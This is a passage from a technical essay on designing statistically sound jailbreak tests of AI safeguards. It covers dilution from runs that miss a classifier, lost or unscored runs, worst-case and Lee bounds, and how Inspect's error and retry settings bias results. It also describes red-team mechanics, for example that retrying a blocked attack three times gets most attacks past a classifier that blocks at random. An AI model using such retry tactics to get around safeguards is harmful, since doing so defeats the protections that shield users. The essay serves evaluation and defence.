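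Dilution reduces power but does not raise the false alarm rate. If the safeguard has no effect, p₁ equals p₀, and a run has the same chance of a jailbreak whether or not it missed the safeguard. If the safeguard makes jailbreaks more likely, dilution shrinks that effect in the same proportion, so misses can hide a harmful effect as well as a beneficial one.

### Contamination

The opposite mistake has the same effect. If a share c of the baseline runs gets the new safeguard by accident, the baseline arm's rate falls to (1−c)·p₀ + c·p₁, and the measured difference becomes:

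measured difference = (1−d−c)·(p₀−p₁)

With 20% misses and 5% contamination, the measured rates in the example are 19.5% and 12%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. If d and c add up to 1, both arms have the same mix of protected and unprotected runs, and the difference disappears. If they add up to more than 1, the difference changes sign. For example, a script with the two model names swapped has d = 1 and c = 1, so it reports the full difference with the wrong sign.

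The formula assumes that the contaminated runs get the safeguard under test, but they often get something else, such as a filter that a colleague switched on for another purpose. *Exact Simulation of Longitudinal Data from Marginal Structural Models* (2025) includes a simulated drug trial in which some patients in the placebo group take SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug. When those drugs had a strong effect on the outcome, raising the share of placebo patients who took them from 5% to 15% cut the power of a 5,000-patient trial from 46.5% to 37.5%. When they had a weak effect, power did not fall (52.0% at the 5% share and 55.0% at the 15% share). Likewise, a stray filter in the baseline arm affects the comparison only to the extent that it stops the attacks in the test. If the same filter runs in both arms, it changes both rates but the comparison remains fair, so it does not count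 as contamination.

### The inverse-square rule

The sample size formula divides by the square of the gap. If everything else in the formula stays the same, shrinking the gap by a factor of 1−d−c multiplies the required runs by the inverse square of that factor:

adjusted n = n / (1−d−c)²

For 20% misses and no contamination, this gives 199/0.64, or 311 runs per arm, which is 112 more than with no misses. About 40 runs in a 199-run arm miss the safeguard, but adding 40 more would not be nearly enough, because the misses stay in the comparison and pull the arm's rate towards the baseline. Some of the new runs would also miss the safeguard.

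Clinical trial researchers have used this rule for decades. In *Statistical Considerations in the Intent-to-Treat Principle* (2000), Lachin derives the diluted difference for two proportions and credits the key assumption, that patients who stop treatment respond exactly like untreated ones, to Lachin (1981) and Lachin and Foulkes (1986). The 1986 paper, *Evaluation of Sample Size and Power for Analyses of Survival*, covers trials that compare how long patients survive, and extends the 1981 method to allow for complications such as patients who stay under observation without keeping to the treatment. Harrell's *cpower*, a function for the statistical language R, applies a modified version of the Lachin and Foulkes correction, using the percentage of noncompliant patients in each group. One of its examples has 25% noncompliance in the treatment group and 15% in the control group. By the inverse-square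 rule, such a trial needs 2.8 times as many patients as one with full compliance.

The same rule appears in several notations, which is a common source of mistakes:

| Source | Form of the rule | Meaning of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Penn State | N/(1−R_O−R_I)² | R_O: treated patients who stop; R_I: control patients who start |
| Kirby and colleagues | N/(c₁+c₂−1)² | c₁, c₂: share of each arm that complies |
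| J-PAL | detectable effect × 1/(c−s) | c, s: share of each arm that gets the treatment |

Penn State's course notes, *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations*, describe a trial that needs 200 patients per group. If 10% of the treatment group stop the treatment and 20% of the control group start it, the trial needs 409 per group. In *Determining the sample size in a clinical trial*, Kirby, Gebski and Keech (2002) start with a trial that needs 100 patients per arm, and show that it needs about 280 if 20% of each arm does the opposite of what it was assigned. J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, uses c for the share of the treatment group that is treated, so its c is 1−d here, not the contamination rate. J-PAL's *Power calculations* wrongly describes the sample size as inversely proportional to c−s, which would double it when only half of the treatment group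 takes part. J-PAL's own example correctly makes it four times as large.

Field experiments often have much worse compliance than drug trials because people can decline what researchers offer. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*, David McKenzie notes that in some microfinance experiments, only 5% to 10% of people offered loans took them. Compared with full take-up, an experiment needs 100 times the sample at 10% take-up and 400 times at 5%. McKenzie later showed, in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, that the rule depends on take-up being unrelated to how much each person would gain.

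If a test script streams 90% of its requests and the output classifier under test skips streamed answers, the evaluator needs about 100 times as many runs as if the classifier checked every answer. It is better to change one line of the script than to add those runs.

### Why 311 runs are not quite enough

McKenzie's worked example follows the rule. A training course raises the profits of the firms that attend from $1,000 to $1,100, with a standard deviation of $1,000. At 90% power, the experiment needs 2,102 firms per group if all the invited firms attend. If only half of them attend, average profits in that group rise to $1,050, and the experiment needs 8,406 firms per group, about four times as many.

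The calculation keeps the standard deviation at $1,000 in both cases, which is reasonable for measurements such as profits or weight. *The Impact of Adherence to Prenatal Multiple Micronutrient Supplements* simulates trials of a supplement that changes weight gain in pregnancy by 1.4 percentage points on the study's scale. With 2,000 participants, cutting adherence from 100% to 90% lowered the average measured effect to 1.26 but left the variance of the estimates unchanged.

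Jailbreak scores are zeros and ones, and their variance depends on the rate. When misses raise the safeguard arm's rate from 10% to 12%, the variance of a score in that arm rises from 0.09 to 0.106. The average of the two arms' rates, which sets the significance threshold, goes from 15% to 16%. The rule ignores both changes. Putting the diluted rates into the full formula gives:

n = (1.960 × 0.518 + 0.842 × 0.515)² / 0.08² = 2.102 / 0.0064 ≈ 329

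So the test needs 329 runs per arm, 18 more than the rule predicts. The gap between the two widens as the miss share rises:

| Miss share | Measured safeguard rate | Runs per arm, rule | Runs per arm, full formula | Power with 199 runs per arm | True difference 199 runs can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 199 | 199 | 80% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 10.5% | 221 | 224 | 75% | 10.5 points |
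| 10% | 11.0% | 246 | 253 | 70% | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 12.0% | 311 | 329 | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 30% | 13.0% | 407 | 441 | 47% | 14.3 points |
| 40% | 14.0% | 553 | 615 | 36% | 16.7 points |
| 50% | 15.0% | 796 | 906 | 26% | 20.0 points |

An evaluator who plans for no misses and runs 199 prompts per model has 59% power instead of 80% if the miss share is 20%. The chance of overlooking a safeguard that halves the jailbreak rate rises from one in five to about two in five. With the 250 prompts per model that Niloy and Rahaman used, the same miss share lowers power from 88% to 69%.

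The last column is 10 points divided by 1−d, and the simple correction is exact here. With 199 runs per arm, the test has 80% power to detect a difference between measured rates of 20% and 10%. At a miss share of 20%, a safeguard with a true rate of 7.5% has a measured rate of 10%, because 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%. A measured difference of 10 points therefore requires a true difference of 12.5 points. At a miss share of 50%, the true difference has to be the full 20 points, so the test reaches 80% power only if the safeguard stops every attack. Above 50%, the test can't reach 80% power for any safeguard.

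The rule sometimes gives more runs than necessary. Misses move the safeguard arm's rate towards the baseline rate, and a yes-or-no score varies most when the rate is 50%. If a strong attack succeeds 80% of the time on the baseline model and 60% with the safeguard, misses move the safeguard arm's rate further from 50% and lower the variance. With 20% misses, the rule gives 127 runs per arm and the full formula gives 123. Contamination in the running example also lowers the variance, because it brings the baseline rate down. With 20% contamination, the full formula gives 295 runs per arm, compared with 329 for 20% misses, while the rule gives 311 for both. The full formula takes no more information than the rule, so the rule is best kept for mental arithmetic.

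### Runs that keep part of the protection

In medicine, it is pessimistic to assume that patients who stop treatment get no benefit from it, and Lachin calls this the worst case. In Lachin's example, a trial with 100 patients per arm has 87.6% power to detect a rise in the response rate from 20% to 40%. If 40% of the treated patients stop and respond no better than untreated patients, power falls to 49% by Lachin's formula. If a third of those who stop still respond, because the drug helped before they stopped, power is about 78%.

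Noncompliers can still benefit substantially from a treatment. *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects* (1994) reports that in the Lipid Research Clinics Trial, noncompliers in the treatment group had 35.2% of the cholesterol reduction that compliers had.

A missed safeguard, by contrast, never operated on the run, so Lachin's worst case is the usual case. A run is partly protected when the safeguard has several parts and only some of them fail. Suppose the new safeguard is an input filter plus an output filter, and the output filter is down for 20% of the runs. If the input filter alone provides half of the benefit, those runs dilute the difference as much as missing the whole safeguard on 10% of runs would, and the test needs 253 runs per arm. These runs should have their own category in the records, because counting them as full misses would overstate the dilution and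 ignoring them would understate it.

Lowering the miss share usually takes less effort than adding runs. In the lipid trial, side effects reduced compliance to 50.8% in the treatment group, compared with 67.3% in the placebo group. If compliance had been equal in both groups, the trial would have needed 41% fewer patients. Trialists can do little about side effects, but an evaluator can often fix a test script in an afternoon. In the running example, cutting the miss share from 20% to 5% reduces the number of runs needed by 105 per arm.

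Another remedy McKenzie suggests for field experiments is to advertise a programme first and then randomise only among applicants. The equivalent here is to confirm that the classifier is responding before assigning a run to either arm, so that during an outage the evaluator holds back runs from both arms. This doesn't catch a classifier that times out halfway through a long prompt, and making the check only on the safeguard arm would defeat its purpose.

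### When both variants should carry a safeguard

So far, runs that miss the safeguard have had the baseline jailbreak rate. This changes when the evaluator compares two safeguards, or two models that each have one. A run that misses its safeguard then tests an unprotected model, which may be far more vulnerable than either protected variant.

Call the variants A and B, with true jailbreak rates of 20% and 10% when protected. If both have the same miss share d, the measured difference is:

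measured difference = (1−d)·(protected difference) + d·(unprotected difference)

The second term can push the result in any direction. With a miss share of 20% in both arms:

| Unprotected rates (A, B) | Measured rates (A, B) | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 28% and 20% | 8 points |
| 80% and 50% | 32% and 18% | 14 points |
| 30% and 80% | 22% and 24% | −2 points |

In the first row, A and B could be the same model with two different classifiers, so the unprotected rates are equal and the difference shrinks as before. But the required sample grows to 447 runs per arm, more than the 311 the rule predicts, because the measured rates are higher and the scores vary more.

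The other two rows assume that the underlying models differ. In the second, model B also has better refusal training, and the misses exaggerate the advantage of its protected version. In the third, model B refuses little by itself and relies on an excellent classifier. It is safer than model A when both are protected, but its measured jailbreak rate is slightly higher when a fifth of the runs are unprotected. A larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

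Misses are even more misleading when they occur in only one arm. Suppose A is the safeguard now in use and never misses, while B is new and misses 20% of its runs, and the model's unprotected rate is 60%. B's measured rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%, the same as A's, so the improvement disappears. With any more misses, B would look worse than A. This pattern is plausible because a new filter on an untested server is more likely to time out than one that has been running for a year. The evaluator might reasonably decide not to deploy B until it stops missing requests, but should not conclude that B is poor at recognising attacks.

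Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials*, simulated the medical version of this problem, in which both groups should get an active treatment. When the reasons for noncompliance did not otherwise affect the outcome, most patterns of noncompliance moved the as-assigned estimate towards zero. The exceptions were patterns in which patients assigned to the new treatment got no treatment, or one worse than both treatments being compared.

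Mo and colleagues were mainly concerned with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by no more than a set margin. An evaluator might run this kind of test on a cheaper classifier meant to replace an expensive one. Mixing up the arms makes them look more alike, so dilution makes the result the developer hopes for more likely. Mo and colleagues simulated trials with 505 patients per arm and a margin of 10 points, in which the new treatment's failure rate was higher by exactly that amount. Such a trial should wrongly pass the treatment 2.5% of the time, but when 10% of patients crossed over to the other arm's treatment, it passed up to 10% of the time. In a safeguard comparison, the crossovers are runs that reach the other variant's classifier, for example because the two variants share a misconfigured server. Adding runs to restore power does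 not remove this bias, but preventing the crossovers or accounting for them when estimating the effect does.

### The floor at low jailbreak rates

When a model is well protected, its jailbreak rate is low, so a few runs that miss the safeguard can account for most of the jailbreaks. Suppose two protected variants have true jailbreak rates of 1% and 0.5%, each misses its safeguard on 2% of runs, and an unprotected run has a 50% chance of a jailbreak. By the inverse-square rule, the comparison would need only 4% more runs, because 1/0.98² is 1.04.

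The measured rates are:

- for the first variant, 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%
- for the second, 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.49%

The gap barely changes, from 0.50 points to 0.49, but the missed runs add a percentage point to each rate. They contribute about half of the first variant's jailbreaks and two-thirds of the second's, which adds variance but no information about the safeguards. The full formula gives 11,146 runs per arm, whereas the rule predicts 4,866. With no misses, the formula would give 4,673.

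Even a modest miss share has a large effect:

| Miss share in both arms | Measured rates | Runs per arm, rule | Runs per arm, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% and 0.50% | 4,673 | 4,673 |
| 0.1% | 1.05% and 0.55% | 4,683 | 4,988 |
| 0.5% | 1.25% and 0.75% | 4,720 | 6,255 |
| 1% | 1.49% and 1.00% | 4,768 | 7,861 |
| 2% | 1.98% and 1.49% | 4,866 | 11,146 |
| 5% | 3.45% and 2.98% | 5,178 | 21,632 |

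Because of the misses, the measured rate can't fall below about d times the unprotected rate, here 0.02 × 50% = 1%. A safeguard that stopped every attack that reached it would still have a measured rate of 1%, and would nearly always fail Kaur's test, which requires 299 runs without a jailbreak. The misses also shrink the relative difference between the variants, since the second variant's true rate is half the first's but its measured rate is only a quarter lower.

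If the miss shares differ, the floors differ too, and the test can find a difference between equally good safeguards. Suppose both variants have a true rate of 1% when protected, but one misses the safeguard in 2% of runs and the other in 4%. Their measured rates are 1.98% and 2.96%, and a test with 3,937 runs per arm has an 80% chance of declaring a difference. Detecting a real fall from 1% to 0.5% takes more runs than that, even when no runs miss the safeguard. If only the better variant in the table has misses, a miss share slightly over 1% cancels all of its advantage.

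A test of one new safeguard against a baseline is less affected by this, because a missed run has only the baseline jailbreak rate. If the baseline rate is 1%, a 2% miss share adds a negligible 0.01 points to a safeguard rate of 0.5%. Missed runs matter more when the baseline is weak and the safeguard is very strong. If a safeguard lowers the rate from 20% to 0.1%, the measured rate with 2% misses is about 0.5%. The improvement is still easy to detect, but it looks like a 40-fold reduction when the true reduction is 200-fold.

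The acceptable miss share thus depends on the rates being compared. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the miss share must be no more than 0.1% to keep the floor within a tenth of the lower rate, and even a 0.1% share raises the required sample size by 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss share is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need records of 2,995 independent runs with no misses.

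## Runs that end without a score

A run is lost when it ends without a score. This can happen because the request hits a rate limit, a server crashes, the model uses up its time or tokens before it answers, or the judge returns something that the script can't read as a yes or a no. A run that misses the safeguard still gets a score, so it doesn't count as lost.

Runs often end without a score in tests of agents, where models carry out long tasks with tools. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, filters out about 27% of trials because of infrastructure failures such as sandbox crashes and authentication errors. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up software, lists 768 scored runs and 349 that ended without a usable result, 215 of them because API calls failed on every retry. A jailbreak test that sends one prompt and reads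 one answer probably loses far fewer runs.

Different models can lose runs for different reasons. In the simulated supply chain of *MANGO Arena* (2026), 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed in the first round, as did 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna. Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests per minute, and its failures stopped once the script stayed within the limit. Seven DeepSeek calls still failed in the next round because the model used all 12,000 output tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. The software had treated every failed call as an order for zero goods and logged a rule violation, so technical failures looked like bad decisions until the researchers counted them separately.

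The judge model can also fail to return a score. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models on picking which of two passages better answers a query, using a collection of COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of these requests and gave malformed output on a further 22.4%, while nearly all the other judges declined none. A judge in a jailbreak test reads much more alarming text and seems likely to decline most often on the answers that contain real harmful help.

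### What random loss costs

If runs disappear at random, the remaining ones have the same jailbreak rate on average as the full set. The evaluator only has to start with enough runs to end up with the required number of scores. If a share *w* of the runs ends without a score:

runs to start per arm = n / (1−w)

When 20% of runs miss the safeguard, the running example needs 329 scored runs per arm. If 10% of runs also end without a score, the evaluator needs to start 329/0.9, or 366, runs per arm. Starting with only 329 gives about 296 scores per arm, and power drops from 80% to 76%. Penn State applies the same correction to a trial that needs 200 patients per group. If 15% are expected to leave before the final measurement, the trial needs to enroll 236 per group.

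Lost runs cost much less than missed safeguards:

| Share of runs affected | Runs per arm if they are lost | Runs per arm if they miss the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 210 | 224 |
| 10% | 222 | 253 |
| 20% | 249 | 329 |
| 30% | 285 | 441 |
| 50% | 398 | 906 |

Lost runs don't change the difference between the arms, but misses shrink it, and the sample-size formula squares that difference. A classifier that is down for a fifth of the test therefore requires fewer extra runs if it fails closed and the evaluator treats the affected runs as lost. The safeguard arm then needs 249 runs and the baseline arm still needs 199. If the classifier fails open, each arm needs 329. This holds only if the outage is unrelated to the prompts.

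### When loss depends on the answer

Comparing only the scored runs is safe if a run's chance of being lost is unrelated to the result it would have had in either arm. According to EGAP's guide for field experimenters, *10 Things to Know About Missing Data*, nobody can verify this condition from the data, so the evaluator has to judge whether it is plausible.

In a jailbreak test, whether a run gets a score often depends on its outcome. Harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, so they are more likely to hit a time or token limit. Suppose no run misses the safeguard, and each arm loses 30% of its jailbreaks but only 5% of its other runs. The measured rates are then 15.6% and 7.6% instead of 20% and 10%, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8. This error is tolerable because, if the safeguard did nothing, the losses would distort both arms equally and would not create a false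 difference.

Losing runs is much worse when the loss depends on the answer in only one arm. Suppose a safeguard has no effect, so the true jailbreak rate is 20% in both arms, but its output check slows long answers so much that half of the jailbreaks exceed the test script's time limit. A user who waited would still have received them. Of every 100 runs in the safeguard arm, 10 are lost, and the other 90 contain 10 jailbreaks, a rate of 11.1%. The safeguard therefore appears to cut the jailbreak rate nearly in half, and a larger test would make this false result more statistically significant.

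### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about the lost runs can find the lowest and highest possible jailbreak rates by counting none of those runs as jailbreaks, then all of them. Suppose each arm has 1,000 runs and loses 10% of them, and the jailbreak rate among the scored runs is 20% in the baseline arm and 12% in the safeguard arm. The baseline arm then has 180 known jailbreaks and 100 unknown results, so its full rate is between 18% and 28%. The safeguard arm has 108 known jailbreaks and 100 unknown results, so its full rate is between 10.8% and 20.8%.

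The difference is smallest, at 18% − 20.8% = −2.8 points, if every lost baseline run was a refusal and every lost safeguard run was a jailbreak. It is largest, at 28% − 10.8% = 17.2 points, in the opposite case. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a safeguard that slightly raises the jailbreak rate to one that is twice as effective as it looked. EGAP calls these limits extreme value bounds or Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

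For a yes-or-no score, the distance between the bounds equals the sum of the shares of runs lost in the two arms, here 20 percentage points. More runs do not narrow it if each arm still loses 10%. With 366 runs per arm, chance variation adds roughly five points of uncertainty at each end, and a larger sample reduces only this part.

| Lost in each arm | Possible difference when the measured rates are 20% and 12% |
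|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8 to 9.8 points |
| 5% | 2.6 to 12.6 points |
| 10% | −2.8 to 17.2 points |
| 20% | −13.6 to 26.4 points |

The range stays above zero only if each arm loses less than 7.4% of its runs. The limit is far stricter when jailbreaks are rare. With measured rates of 1% and 0.5%, the limit is just under 0.5%, or 23 lost runs in an arm of 4,673.

The extremes are usually implausible, so it helps to ask how much the lost runs would have to differ from the scored ones to change the conclusion. If the lost baseline runs had the same 20% jailbreak rate as the scored ones, the two arms would have equal jailbreak rates only if 92% of the lost safeguard runs were jailbreaks. Few evaluators would believe that if the runs were lost to rate-limit errors, but it is more plausible if they were lost because the judge refused to score the answers.

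### Lee's narrower bounds

The economist David Lee (2008) faced a severe version of this problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, which tested whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. People without a job have no wage to measure, and more than 40% of the sample were not employed four years after random assignment. The worst-case bounds on the wage effect ran from −75% to +80%. With a different method, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%.

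Lee's method removes scores from the arm that has more of them until both arms have the same share of scored runs. The evaluator doesn't know which scores to remove, so they do the calculation twice, once removing jailbreaks and once removing refusals. Suppose each arm has 1,000 runs, and 5% of the baseline runs and 15% of the safeguard runs end without a score. The baseline arm has 950 scores with 190 jailbreaks (20%), and the safeguard arm has 850 scores with 102 jailbreaks (12%). The evaluator removes 100 baseline scores. If all 100 are jailbreaks, the baseline rate becomes 90/850, or 10.6%. If all are refusals, it becomes 190/850, or 22.4%. The baseline rate minus the safeguard rate is therefore between −1.4 and 10.4 percentage points.

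| Lost (baseline, safeguard) | Worst-case bounds | Lee's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | −2.8 to 17.2 points | 8 points exactly |
| 8%, 12% | −4.2 to 15.8 points | 4.4 to 8.9 points |
| 5%, 15% | −6.2 to 13.8 points | −1.4 to 10.4 points |

Lee's bounds apply only to runs that would get a score whichever arm they were in. They also require monotonicity, the assumption that the safeguard may cause some runs to end without a score or prevent some from doing so, but not both. If that is true and the two arms lose equal shares of their runs, they lose the same kinds of runs, so there is nothing to trim.

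A safeguard can easily break this assumption. An output classifier adds delay, so some harmless answers time out that would otherwise have finished. It also stops some long harmful answers before they reach the time limit, which they would have hit in the baseline arm. Both arms might lose 10% of their runs, but on different prompts, and Lee's bounds would then be too narrow. Lee describes a variant by Zhang and Rubin that does not assume monotonicity. With 10% lost in each arm, it gives −3.5 to 21.5 points, so nearly all the precision in the first row of the table comes from the assumption.

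Even if monotonicity holds, Lee's bounds are wide when one group is missing a much larger share of its results than the other. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, trimmed 29.3% of the control group's results on one task. The estimated effect on a yes-or-no outcome was +15 points, with Lee's bounds at −10 and +31. The paper advises extra caution because monotonicity is doubtful for that task.

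### How Inspect's settings change the rate

Evaluation software has to do something with a failed run, and the setting can change the jailbreak rate. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes the options in Inspect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs in the safeguard arm finish, with 108 jailbreaks, and 100 fail before the model answers:

| Setting | What Inspect does | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|
| fail_on_error=True (the default) | Stops the evaluation at the first error | None, since it stops after about ten runs |
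| fail_on_error=0.1 | Leaves failed runs unscored, and fails the evaluation if they exceed 10% | 108/900 = 12% |
| fail_on_error=False | Leaves failed runs unscored, however many there are | 108/900 = 12% |
| retry_on_error=3 | Repeats a failed run up to three times | About 12% if the errors are random |
| score_on_error | Scores whatever the run had produced | 108/1,000 = 10.8% if the scorer counts a missing answer as no jailbreak |

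The 10% tolerance applies to each evaluation separately. If each arm is run as its own evaluation, a baseline arm with 1% errors and a safeguard arm with 9% errors both pass, even though the imbalance is a warning sign.

Unreadable judge verdicts do not count towards the tolerance. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect's built-in judges mark such a run as unscored, which is not an error and does not trigger a retry. Inspect leaves the run out of the rate and counts it separately, but that count can miss unscored runs when the evaluator sends each prompt several times. If a prompt produces one jailbreak and one unscored result, Inspect by default averages the available scores to 1.0 and reports no unscored samples for that prompt. The unscored result then appears only in the scores of the individual repeats.

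A run that reaches a time, message or token limit ends early but still gets a score. According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, this is "nearly always" the score of a failed attempt. In a jailbreak test, that would usually mean "no jailbreak", but an unfinished run can still succeed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed. A tight limit can affect many answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian language model, reports that a cap of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of the answers in a comparison of five models. All the answers were then regenerated with a cap of 1,024. If an answer breaks off just before the dangerous instructions, a judge may well score it as harmless.

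### Why retries are not neutral

Retrying a failed run is usually the right remedy when the cause was a rate limit or a dead server, but UK AISI warns that retries can cause "distribution shift". If certain inputs trigger errors more often, retries give the model more attempts at them, which can raise its success rate on those inputs. The institute advises evaluators to check whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from those of other runs.

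Retries can also hide a bias without removing it. In the earlier example of the useless safeguard, half of the jailbreaks timed out. If every prompt has the same 20% chance of a jailbreak and the script retries each timeout until it gets a score, the measured rate is 11.1%, the same as when the evaluator drops the lost runs. But every run now has a score, so the loss is visible only in the record of retries.

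A judge failure can have the same effect. When an API error interrupts the judge, an Inspect retry can rerun the whole sample, so the model under test answers again. If harmful answers cause the judge's requests to fail more often, each retry replaces a probable jailbreak with a new attempt that may end in a refusal. It would be better to keep the original answer and repeat only the scoring.

*Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, repeats a run only after a documented infrastructure fault. It keeps the configuration the same and never picks the best of several valid attempts. It counts wrong answers and exhausted budgets as results. *Accelerate Bench* chooses which runs to include by their completion time and status, never by their scores. These rules prevent researchers from choosing favourable results, but they can't correct for faults that happen more often on harmful answers.

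### When a block counts as an error

The most damaging mistake is to exclude attacks that the safeguard blocked. Suppose the baseline model gives harmful help in 200 of 1,000 attacks, and a classifier blocks half of all attacks, including half of those 200. The safeguard arm then has 100 jailbreaks in 1,000 runs, or 10%. If the script records the 500 blocks as errors and drops them, the rate becomes 100/500, or 20%, the same as the baseline. If the classifier blocks 600 attacks and still prevents 100 jailbreaks, the measured rate is 100/400, or 25%, so the safeguard appears to raise the jailbreak rate even though it halves it.

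With Claude, this mistake doesn't happen by default, because a classifier's block arrives as a normal response, which Inspect scores unless the option fail_on_refusal is on and turns it into an error. UK AISI offers this option because, in a test of ability, a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a failure to do the task. In a jailbreak test, zero is the correct score for a refusal, so the option should stay off for the model under test. But when the judge refuses, the evaluator has no measurement, and turning that refusal into an error at least makes it count toward the error tolerance.

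Retrying blocked requests also biases the comparison against the safeguard. If the classifier blocks each attempt with an independent probability of one half, 94% of attacks get past it within three retries. The jailbreak rate then rises from 10% to about 19%, even if the evaluator counts attacks that are still blocked as safe. Inspect's built-in agent deepagent retries a refusal three times by default. Retrying may be a fair way to model a persistent attacker, but only if the evaluator intended to test one. The baseline arm then needs the same number of attempts.

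Researchers handle missing answers in different ways. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, count blocks by the provider (HTTP error 403) and empty responses as refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) excludes answers for which the judge returned no label. Both choices are reasonable, with one exception. An empty response may come from a server fault or an exhausted token budget. If a useless safeguard caused 10% of runs to come back empty for such reasons, counting those runs as refusals would lower its measured jailbreak rate from 20% to 18%.

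## When the safeguard is missed on the prompts where it matters most

With 20% of runs missing the safeguard, the running example needs 329 runs per arm if the misses are independent of the prompt. Suppose instead that the safeguard is a classifier that times out on long prompts, which are also the prompts the model handles worst without it. Even if 20% of runs still miss the safeguard, they are now the runs it would have helped most, and the test may need three times as many runs.

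### What independence requires

The safeguard's benefit on a prompt is the jailbreak rate without the safeguard minus the rate with it. Each prompt also has a miss chance, the probability that a run in the safeguard arm misses the safeguard. Averaged over all prompts, the miss chance is the miss share *d* and the benefit is p₀−p₁, which is 10 points in the running example.

On a single prompt, the safeguard helps only in the runs that get it, so the two arms differ by (1 − miss chance) × benefit. The measured difference is the average of this product over all prompts. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. In general, a covariance has to be subtracted:

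measured difference = (1−d)·(average benefit) − Cov(miss chance, benefit)

The covariance between miss chance and benefit is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when misses concentrate on the prompts where the safeguard helps most, and the dilution formula is exact only when the covariance is zero. A prompt's vulnerability limits the benefit. The safeguard can lower the jailbreak rate by at most 3 percentage points on a prompt that works 3% of the time without it, but by up to 44 points on one that works 44% of the time.

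Raudenbush, Reardon and Nomi (2012) derive the same relation in *Statistical Analysis for Multisite Trials Using Instrumental Variables With Random Coefficients* for education programmes, where people offered a place may not take it up. They use compliance, which is one minus the miss chance, so their covariance has a plus sign. In their extreme case, everyone who would benefit from a programme stays away, for example because they are too depressed to attend, so offering it has zero measured effect.

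They call the condition for the simple formula the "no compliance-effect covariance" assumption, and consider it plausible when people cannot foresee how much they would gain or when everyone gains the same. The assumption can fail in a jailbreak test, even though foresight plays no part, because a common cause can make misses and benefits correlated. This happens, for example, if length makes a prompt both more dangerous and slower to check.

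The formula also assumes that, for a given prompt, a miss is unrelated to what the model would have answered. An output filter can break this assumption because harmful answers are longer and take more time to check. Suppose the filter blocks half of the harmful answers it reads, but times out on half of all harmful answers and an eighth of the others. The miss share is 20%, and dilution predicts a difference of 8 points, but the actual difference is 5. The formula still works here if the average is taken over individual runs instead of prompts.

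### Long prompts and short prompts

The overall rates of 20% and 10% in the running example could come from this mixture:

| Prompts | Share of the set | Rate without the safeguard | Rate with it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 14% | 8% | 6 points |
| Long | 20% | 44% | 18% | 26 points |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

If every long prompt misses the safeguard and no short one does, the miss share is 20%. The short prompts have a jailbreak rate of 8% and the long ones stay at 44%, so the safeguard arm's rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 44% = 15.2%. The measured difference is 4.8 points, compared with the 8 points predicted by dilution. The remaining 3.2 points are the covariance between miss chance and benefit, which is the average of their product (0.2 × 26 = 5.2 points) minus the product of their averages (0.2 × 10 = 2 points).

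By the full formula, detecting a fall from 20% to 15.2% takes 987 runs per arm. An evaluator who planned for independent misses and stopped at 329 would have 37% power. The table shows less extreme patterns, all with the same miss share of 20%:

| Miss chance, long prompts | Miss chance, short prompts | Measured difference | Runs per arm needed | Power with 329 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
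| 100% | 0% | 4.8 points | 987 | 37% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.8 points | 469 | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.0 points | 329 | 80% |
| 0% | 25% | 8.8 points | 266 | 88% |

In the last row, the misses fall only on short prompts, where the safeguard has less effect, so the test needs fewer runs than the dilution formula predicts. Misses can even leave the required number of runs unchanged. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are blunt requests that the baseline model always refuses, and the other prompts have jailbreak rates of 25% without the safeguard and 12.5% with it. If all the misses fall on the blunt requests, the measured rates are still 20% and 10%, and 199 runs per arm are enough.

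Misses can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is, which dilution never does. Some safeguards raise the jailbreak rate on some prompts, and missing the safeguard on those prompts lowers the measured rate. Suppose the safeguard raises the rate from 10% to 20% on a fifth of the prompts and cuts it from 22.5% to 7.5% on the rest. The overall rate again falls from 20% to 10% if the safeguard always runs. If runs miss it on every prompt in the first group and on no others, the measured difference is 12 percentage points instead of 10.

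The covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of the miss chance times the standard deviation of the benefit, so an evaluator who knows something about how misses arise can estimate its maximum. In the long-and-short example, the benefit has a standard deviation of 8 points. When all long prompts miss and no short ones do, the miss chance has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the covariance reaches its maximum of 3.2 points. If a flaky server instead gives every prompt a miss chance near 20%, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the covariance is at most 0.4 points. The measured difference is then at least 7.6 points, and at worst the test needs 368 runs per arm instead of 329.

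### What the data can reveal

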